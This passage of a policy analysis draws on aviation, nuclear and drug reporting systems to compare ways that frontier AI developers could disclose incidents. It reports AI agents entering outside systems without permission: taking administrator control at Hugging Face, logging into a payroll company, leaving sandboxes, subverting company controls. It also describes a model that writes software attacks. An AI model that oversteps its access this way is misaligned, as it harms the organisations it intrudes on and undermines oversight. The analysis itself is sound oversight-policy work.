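Across these cases, disclosure worked best when it named the company, reached someone who could cost the company money or cause it trouble, and concerned a fault the company could fix. California's planned yearly summary of AI incidents will be anonymous, so nobody can use it to pressure a particular laboratory. New York's 72-hour report names the developer, but it goes only to an office that can't order the developer to stop.

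### How pilots report their own mistakes

Public exposure gives people a reason to hide problems that others haven't noticed. Aviation has a separate system for such problems. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

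The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA took over the collection of reports, since it had technical knowledge and no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of an unsafe event. The person's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
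2. At least two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or other specialists, read the report. They may telephone the sender for missing details.
3. If the hazard needs quick attention, NASA alerts the FAA or another organisation that can fix it, without naming the sender.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the sender as proof. It removes details that could identify the people involved.
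5. The anonymous report can go into a public database, and NASA discusses selected cases in a monthly newsletter.

The proof of reporting matters because it can give the pilot limited immunity. The FAA may still learn of the event from another source and find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was unintentional and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no other violation in the previous five years and have reported within 10 days of the event or of becoming aware of it. NASA passes information about accidents and crimes to the authorities, so the protection essentially covers near misses.

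NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Specific fixes to charts, procedures and equipment have followed its alerts, which is good evidence that it finds hazards. Nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented, because it covers the whole country, leaving no comparison group, and flying became safer for many other reasons. NASA also warns that the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, since people choose whether to send them.

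A similar system for AI would suit the payroll case well. The engineer who mistook the login for a badly configured test could report it, and technical readers could warn other laboratories about stray keys. But the engineer's immunity wouldn't protect the company, so its lawyers would worry about liability. A pilot's report is hard to trace among 100,000 others, but there are so few frontier developers that a description of one unusual model might identify both the laboratory and the employee.

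A monthly newsletter would also be too slow to warn affected parties. In July, agents went from sharing Hugging Face credentials to taking administrator-level control in less than two days. The newsletter can teach developers about patterns, but affected parties would still need a direct call.

### Inspection by peers

The American nuclear industry also built its system after a warning failed to spread. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the problem at first but recovered. Operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had not learned from the Davis-Besse incident when they faced a similar failure in March 1979, and their reactor's core partly melted.

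The companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. They feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public and the government against all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. All American nuclear operators belong to it, and its main work has four stages:

1. Plants send in reports on equipment failures and other events. INPO's staff pick out the important ones and send the lessons to every member.
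2. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant. They watch people work and check whether the plant has applied earlier lessons.
3. The team compares the plant with INPO's own standards, which are meant to be higher than the legal minimum, and presents its findings to the company's chief executive.
4. INPO gives the plant a rating. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, but the public doesn't see the ratings.

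Embarrassment in front of other chief executives is a real incentive, but plant owners also have financial and regulatory reasons to heed INPO. They insure one another through a mutual company that considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO's criticism of the management had little effect for years, but peer pressure worked much better once the commission had acted. The commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the company, whose chairman and president both left in 1988.

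Plants did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by 2000. But the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators received better training, and owners had financial reasons to keep plants running. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it to compare. Peer inspection missed at least one serious danger. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a roughly football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid.

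Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and they share some risk, since a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. But in 1979 most nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so an engineer from one utility could inspect another's control room without taking away any customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic's training runs would see methods worth billions to OpenAI. This is a strong reason to use independent evaluators instead of peers, even though peers know the work best.

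A visit every two years would also be far too infrequent, since a laboratory may train and replace several models in that time. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could inspect more often, but it most obviously lacks a regulator like the one that closed Peach Bottom and an insurer that would charge a careless laboratory more.

### Reports that never arrive

A reporting system may miss most of the events it is meant to record. In many countries, doctors are supposed to tell authorities when they suspect that a drug has harmed a patient. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared these reports with other evidence of how many reactions occurred. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some of the studies, but most serious reactions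 still went unreported.

A doctor may not report a drug reaction because they are busy, unsure whether the drug caused it, or convinced that it is already well known. An AI laboratory can have a similar version of each reason. OpenAI, for example, explained its silence about the German wiki partly by saying that it had already documented similar behaviour.

Drug regulators can cope with 94% of reactions going unreported when a drug is widely used, because 10,000 patients with the same reaction would still produce about 600 reports. AI incidents are much rarer. If laboratories had five similar incidents and each had a 6% chance of being reported, there would be a 73% chance that the authority heard of none. However, AI agents leave logs that companies can search automatically, which is an advantage over drug reporting. Anthropic found its three breaches by searching its own records. A duty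 to search the logs may therefore produce more information than another form for staff to fill in.

Voluntary information sharing can decline even when it is legally protected and free, as happened in US cybersecurity. In 2015 Congress protected companies from many lawsuits, including antitrust claims, if they shared information about cyber threats in approved ways. The government also runs a free automated service for exchanging technical signs of attack. In 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of participants had fallen by more than half between 2020 and 2022, and the volume of shared information by more than 90%. The volume fell largely because one major federal contributor stopped sharing.

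Legal protection removes a deterrent to sharing but doesn't create an incentive, so a company can still benefit from everyone else's warnings while contributing none of its own. This is easier to notice in a small group such as the Frontier Model Forum, which has six members, although the other members could still let it happen.

### When openness helps the sellers

One of the best-known examples of harmful transparency comes from Denmark. In 1993 its competition authority began publishing the actual prices, including discounts, that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping that customers would shop around. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year.

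They considered other explanations, such as rising demand, but judged publication the most likely cause. A concrete company that secretly cuts its price can win business before its rivals respond. Once the authority published everyone's discounts, rivals could see a cut and match it, so companies had less to gain from cutting prices. The study has no comparison group as good as the one for mines, but the price increase was large and the mechanism is well understood.

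This result is partly a warning for AI, because frontier developers are few, like the concrete suppliers, and regularly publishing their prices, launch dates or spending could help them compete less, at their customers' expense. It is also somewhat encouraging, because the Danish suppliers held back from discounting once each could see whether the others were holding back too, as the lag model predicts. If laboratories could observe one another's safety testing as clearly, they might refrain from skipping it. Safety testing would be harder to observe than discounts, because a discount is a number that appears repeatedly, while safety testing is complicated and a major launch may happen only a few times a year.

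### Why small numbers matter

It is also hard to measure whether AI disclosure works, because there are few companies and incidents are rare. Suppose that laboratories have 10 serious incidents a year and that a new rule cuts them by 13%, the same as the fall in mining injuries. If incidents occur independently and at random, the fall would be hard to distinguish from chance without about 44 years of data on each side of the rule, including about 440 incidents before it. A fall of 73%, like the one in Johnson's study, would be detectable with about one year on each side, including about 10 incidents before the rule.

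The mine and workplace researchers largely avoided this problem by counting safety violations, which are far more common than deaths. AI researchers could similarly count near misses, such as agents that leave a sandbox without harming anyone. But laboratories would need to search for near misses in the same way before and after the new rule. Otherwise, a laboratory that starts looking harder will find more of them, and its record will seem to get worse even as its safety improves.

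## Which disclosures most help others to react?

Legislators can't wait decades for data before deciding what AI developers must disclose. For now, they can judge each possible disclosure using five questions based on what went wrong in 2026 and what worked in older industries. The answers depend on who receives the information.

### Five tests

1. Does the fact change a decision the recipient can take? "An agent used this access key at 14:10 on Tuesday" tells a payroll company which key to cancel. "Our agents sometimes behave unexpectedly" doesn't help it decide anything.
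2. Does it arrive in time? A company needs to hear about a stolen password within hours, while a legislature may have months. Restraint between rivals, in the lag model, survives only if news of cheating arrives soon enough.
3. Can the recipient check it? Checking is easiest when the disclosure points to something in the recipient's own records.
4. Does it avoid giving away dangerous or competitive know-how? A working attack is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a training method is valuable to rivals.
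5. Does the recipient have the means to act? The Frontier Model Forum warned in May 2026 that a duty to report incidents doesn't create the capacity to respond to them.

A disclosure that does badly on one test can't easily make up for it on the others. Suppose a warning has a 90% chance of being relevant, a 90% chance of arriving in time and a 90% chance of being believed, but only a 20% chance of reaching someone able to act. If these chances are independent, the warning leads to action 15% of the time. Making it perfectly punctual raises the figure to 16%, while doubling the recipient's ability to act raises it to 29%. In a case like this, an authority would gain more by hiring people to answer warnings than by shortening the deadline. (The know-how test works differently, because a leak can do harm even if no recipient reacts.)

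### Eight disclosures compared

The tables rank eight disclosures from most to least helpful. The ranking and grades are a reasoned judgement, since no study has compared them.

| Disclosure | Recipient and decision | Present duty | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice to an affected party | The party: which passwords to cancel, which systems to check | None under SB 53 or the EU code; other laws, such as those on personal data, may apply | Moderate: the Hugging Face timeline shows how much an early warning could have helped |
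| 2. Safety methods and failures | Other developers: whether to adopt a safeguard or fix the same flaw | General descriptions in release reports and EU Model Reports; detailed exchange is voluntary | Moderate for failures, weak for methods |
| 3. Near miss | Other developers: whether to search their own records for the same problem | Almost none; SB 53 covers some cases of deception | Moderate: aviation reports have led to specific fixes |
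| 4. Incident report | An authority: whether to investigate or warn others | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois from 2027; 2 to 15 days under the EU code | Weak: the clearest reaction, Anthropic's, followed a public notice |
| 5. Capabilities in internal use | Governments: whether to prepare defences or ask for tighter security | Confidential risk summaries in California and under Illinois's new law; EU Model Reports on release | Weak: mostly argument |
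| 6. Measures of AI-automated research | Governments and embedded evaluators: whether human checks are keeping up | None in force; some companies publish figures voluntarily | Weak: the measures are new |
| 7. Computing capacity | Governments: whom to supervise, and whether others are keeping an agreement to limit training | Computing used to train a model, to the EU AI Office on request; no general duty covers total capacity | Weak for AI |
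| 8. Planned training or release | Governments: when to have testers and defenders ready | Early notice of the most advanced models, and six-month plans, to the EU AI Office | Weak for the benefits, stronger for the harm if rivals find out |

| Disclosure | Changes a decision | In time | Checkable | Safe to share | Means to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to an affected party | Yes | Yes, if prompt | Yes | Yes | Usually |
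| Safety methods and failures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Near miss | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Incident report | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Capabilities in internal use | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Measures of AI-automated research | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Computing capacity | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No, without an agreement |
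| Planned training or release | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |

Notifying an affected party helps most because the recipient has a strong reason to act and can check the notice against its own logs. The developer needs to reveal almost nothing about its model to do this.

Safety failures come next because different developers' models often have the same ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites research showing that a jailbreak for one language model can work on many others. A developer that hears of a jailbreak can test it on its own model the same day. Anyone else who hears of it can try it just as quickly, so working examples should be shared privately.

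Incident reports rank lower than their legal importance might suggest, because they go to an authority, which usually isn't the party at risk. They would rank second if authorities passed on warnings within days. Bommasani and colleagues, whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to implement, suggested letting agencies share anonymised findings with other developers who could benefit, but SB 53 provides only a yearly summary.

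Someone who thinks the greatest danger is a secret breakthrough inside a laboratory would give priority to disclosing the capabilities of models in internal use. Outsiders can discover some incidents themselves, but they are unlikely to discover a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why the present rules don't reveal much about such models. Companies often use versions that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and may let these versions edit code or start training runs. A government that looks only at tests of the public version could therefore underestimate the risk.

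Kwon and Casper also point out that California receives summaries without the underlying test results and can't independently find out which internal systems exist. SB 53 doesn't define which changes to a model require an update between summaries, so a laboratory could give an agent much wider powers in January and not mention it until March. The disclosure is still worth keeping, but it should be improved. If an embedded evaluator could check the summaries, disclosures about internal capabilities would rank above ordinary incident reports.

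The bottom two, computing capacity and plans, are mainly facts about a rival's position. Computing capacity is hard to hide completely because data centres are large and take time to build. Capacity shows what a company could train, but not what it is training or how carefully. Plans are more useful to a government that needs time to prepare, but sharing them with rivals carries commercial and antitrust risks.

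### Measuring how much research AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index shows how hard it can be to act on a published number. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that its model Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

The case for publishing such figures is strong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside laboratories. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this evidence is available almost entirely through patchy, voluntary releases.

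The Index is timely, since the August figure came out in September, but it is less easy to check, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Staff surveys wouldn't necessarily be better. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey gave little information about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating all of it.

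The Index doesn't measure that speedup, so a government couldn't use it to judge the pace of AI development. Suppose 26% is the share of working time, and each piece of work has to wait for the one before. Even if Claude did its share instantly, the whole process would become only about 35% faster, because the other 74% would take as long as before. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. More staff, more computing power or Claude's help with the other 74% could account for the difference.

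The larger problem is deciding what to do with the number. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that OpenAI publishes similar measures, including how often its agents succeed and how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. Neither company has proposed a level at which it would limit automation, and none of their measures shows whether staff still understand the work. An official who reads "26%" cannot tell whether to act at 30% or 80%.

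*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and recommends reading them together. For example, if AI makes more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, human oversight may be falling behind. That combination gives an authority a better reason to act than either figure alone. Some measures, such as the number of times AI systems subvert a company's controls, require the company's help. Outsiders can start to use public sources to estimate others, such as how companies divide their computing power between uses.

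Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. With so few companies, publishing an industry total would still reveal information about each one. If three companies report an average automation rate of 30%, a company with a rate of 20% can work out that the other two average 35%. With only two companies, each could work out the other's exact figure. A government that saw only the total wouldn't know which company to question.

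### One finding, four recipients

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, recommends that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, gives a more detailed proposal for reporting capabilities that can help people or harm them. It borrows from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's makers in private and publish later. Under the proposal, whoever finds such a capability reports it to a coordinator, ideally a government body, which passes important reports to defenders who can reduce the danger.

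In an invented case, a laboratory discovers halfway through training that its model can find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks. The model finds 40 flaws in a free program that hospitals and banks use to open compressed files, and writes attacks for 12 of the flaws. Three volunteers maintain the program.

The volunteers need to know exactly what the flaws are, how to reproduce them and a date before which the laboratory won't publish. They don't need to know how the laboratory trained the model or what else it can do. Their main problem is capacity. If they can fix two flaws a week, the 12 most dangerous will take six weeks and all 40 will take 20. The laboratory can help by reporting the most dangerous flaws first and including draft repairs written by its model.

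The government needs the test results, enough access to the model to confirm them, and an account of how the laboratory protects the model from theft. It also needs an estimate of when others might build something similar. Agencies that protect hospitals and banks need to know which program to update, but not how the attacks work. The laboratory can withhold its training method from all of them. It should also contact the volunteers itself, because some governments keep flaws secret so they can use them for spying.

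A rival laboratory needs the test, so that it can check its own models, and a description of any safeguards that worked, but not the 40 flaws, the training method or the release date. Saying "our model passed this test" also reveals how advanced the model is, which is risky in a close race. A coordinator could reduce this risk by sending the test to every developer without giving the result or naming the laboratory that suggested it. Rivals might still guess that somebody had a good reason to send it.

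The public eventually needs to know that the capability exists, what the laboratory has done about it and which updates to install. Until the fixes are ready, the laboratory should withhold the name of the affected program, because attackers who knew it could start looking for the same flaws.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a similar scenario that ends well. A government agency confirms the finding, the developer tightens its security, and together they use the model to repair critical infrastructure. A year later, a hostile state builds a comparable model, but its attacks have little effect. The scenario is hypothetical, so it illustrates how the process could work but isn't evidence that it would.

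Even a willing finder may hesitate to report. Companies worry that a government will leak their secrets. An outside tester who gets a model to reveal classified nuclear information might commit a crime simply by receiving the answer. The proposal also built on a federal duty to report some test results. That duty lapsed when President Trump revoked President Biden's order.

### When should the public hear?

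The main proposals differ most on telling the public before a model's release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, disagreed about SB 1047 but agreed on transparency. Their *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) proposes that a laboratory tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. The laboratory would not disclose how it reached the capability. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the laboratory.

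Kokotajlo and Ball also want laboratories to publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, along with their safety cases, which are arguments that a model won't cause a catastrophe. Scientists could then find mistakes in the safety cases, although no regulator would have to approve these documents. Their fourth measure is protection for whistleblowers. They say companies could adopt all four measures voluntarily or legislators could require them.

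One political argument for early public disclosure is that if only a few companies and senior officials know about a world-changing system, the resulting imbalance of power is incompatible with republican government.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) shares the fear of concentrated power but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about informing the public. It recommends that a developer prepare a system card before it starts using a highly advanced model internally, and share the card with the staff allowed to use the model and with selected government agencies. The public would learn about the rules and oversight for internal use but little about the model itself, partly because more detail could encourage a race.

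*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* helps explain when each side is right. It argues that defenders have time to prepare only if attackers don't know that the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Once a public announcement reveals the capability, defenders have time only if attackers can't get such a model. An early announcement therefore does little harm if the laboratory guards its model well and nobody else is likely to match it for two years. But if a freely available model will probably match it in three months, the announcement could prompt attackers to look for flaws before the volunteers have finished their repairs.

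The risk of a race is harder to avoid. Even from an anonymous announcement, every laboratory would learn that the capability is achievable, and there are so few laboratories that rivals may guess which one achieved it. But the plan by Stix and colleagues has its own weakness, since it relies on officials to act in the public interest with information that the public can't see. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the government at once and the public after a fixed delay of, say, 90 days, which an independent body could extend if defenders needed more time.

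Some proposals go much further. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by someone who had just run a long process to inform the public about loss-of-control risk at AI companies, argues that full openness would make AI much easier to govern. Evaluators such as METR currently have to justify each item before they can publish it. Full openness would remove that requirement, but it would also give every competitor, state and criminal the methods for building the most dangerous models. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* is more selective. It is part of a proposed agreement between the United States and China that wouldn't require either to trust the other. It treats algorithms, data centres and training runs separately when considering who should see them and after what delay.

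### How much should the law require?

In July 2025, two months before California adopted SB 53, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed a deliberately light set of rules. The largest developers would publish a safety framework, certify that they followed it, and publish a system card with each model. The law would prohibit them from lying about their compliance. Anthropic argued that more detailed standards could do more harm than good because evaluation methods go out of date within months. A law could still stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they had been making voluntarily.

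That is a good argument against fixing the details of a test in law. It is less persuasive against incident reporting, which doesn't depend on evaluation methods and isn't among the core requirements that Anthropic listed. The proposal was stricter than SB 53 in one respect, since Anthropic suggested research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year as a possible threshold. That would cover laboratories with rich investors and little revenue, which SB 53 misses.

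Bommasani and colleagues consider several other objections to mandatory disclosure. American law limits the government's power to compel speech, but courts are more likely to accept required disclosure of plain facts than of opinions. Companies can protect trade secrets by giving sensitive facts only to the government and publishing what their competitors already know. Critics also warn of "transparency washing", in which companies publish a lot without changing their behavior. Bommasani and colleagues answer that governments should decide in advance how they will use the information.

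They believe that AI companies share so little now that they could reveal more with little or no harm to security or innovation. That is probably true of test methods and the terms on which outside evaluators work, but it is less true of the findings that Anthropic redacted from METR's November study.

The arguments for narrow incident reporting are that officials have limited attention and that handling reports costs money. Like the Forum, Bommasani and colleagues want to start with a tightly defined set of harms. They would widen the criteria as officials learned from the reports. They cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be much larger. Under their proposal, reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

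Starting with narrow rules is sensible only if someone widens them later. A system that counts only completed harm won't collect reports of the near misses that would show officials what to add. Leaving near misses to the Forum wouldn't fill the gap, because the Forum told a government workshop in May 2026 that it isn't involved in mandatory reporting. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer could avoid some reporting duties by testing its models thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. This looks risky because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of that kind in 2026.

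Stix and colleagues propose defining an incident as any event that contradicts or weakens a claim in the model's safety case, whether or not it causes harm. If a developer had claimed that its agents couldn't enter outside systems, the login at the payroll company would count, even though nothing broke. This definition would filter out everyday anomalies and still catch many near misses. But a developer with a vague safety case would have little to report, so someone would have to check that the claims were specific.

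The arguments for requiring little disclosure are weakest for disclosures to affected parties. A short notice of which system an agent entered, when and how doesn't overwhelm a regulator with reports, reveal a training method or depend on a test that will soon be out of date. A legislature could require this notice whenever a developer reasonably suspects unauthorised access, and still leave most other disclosures voluntary.
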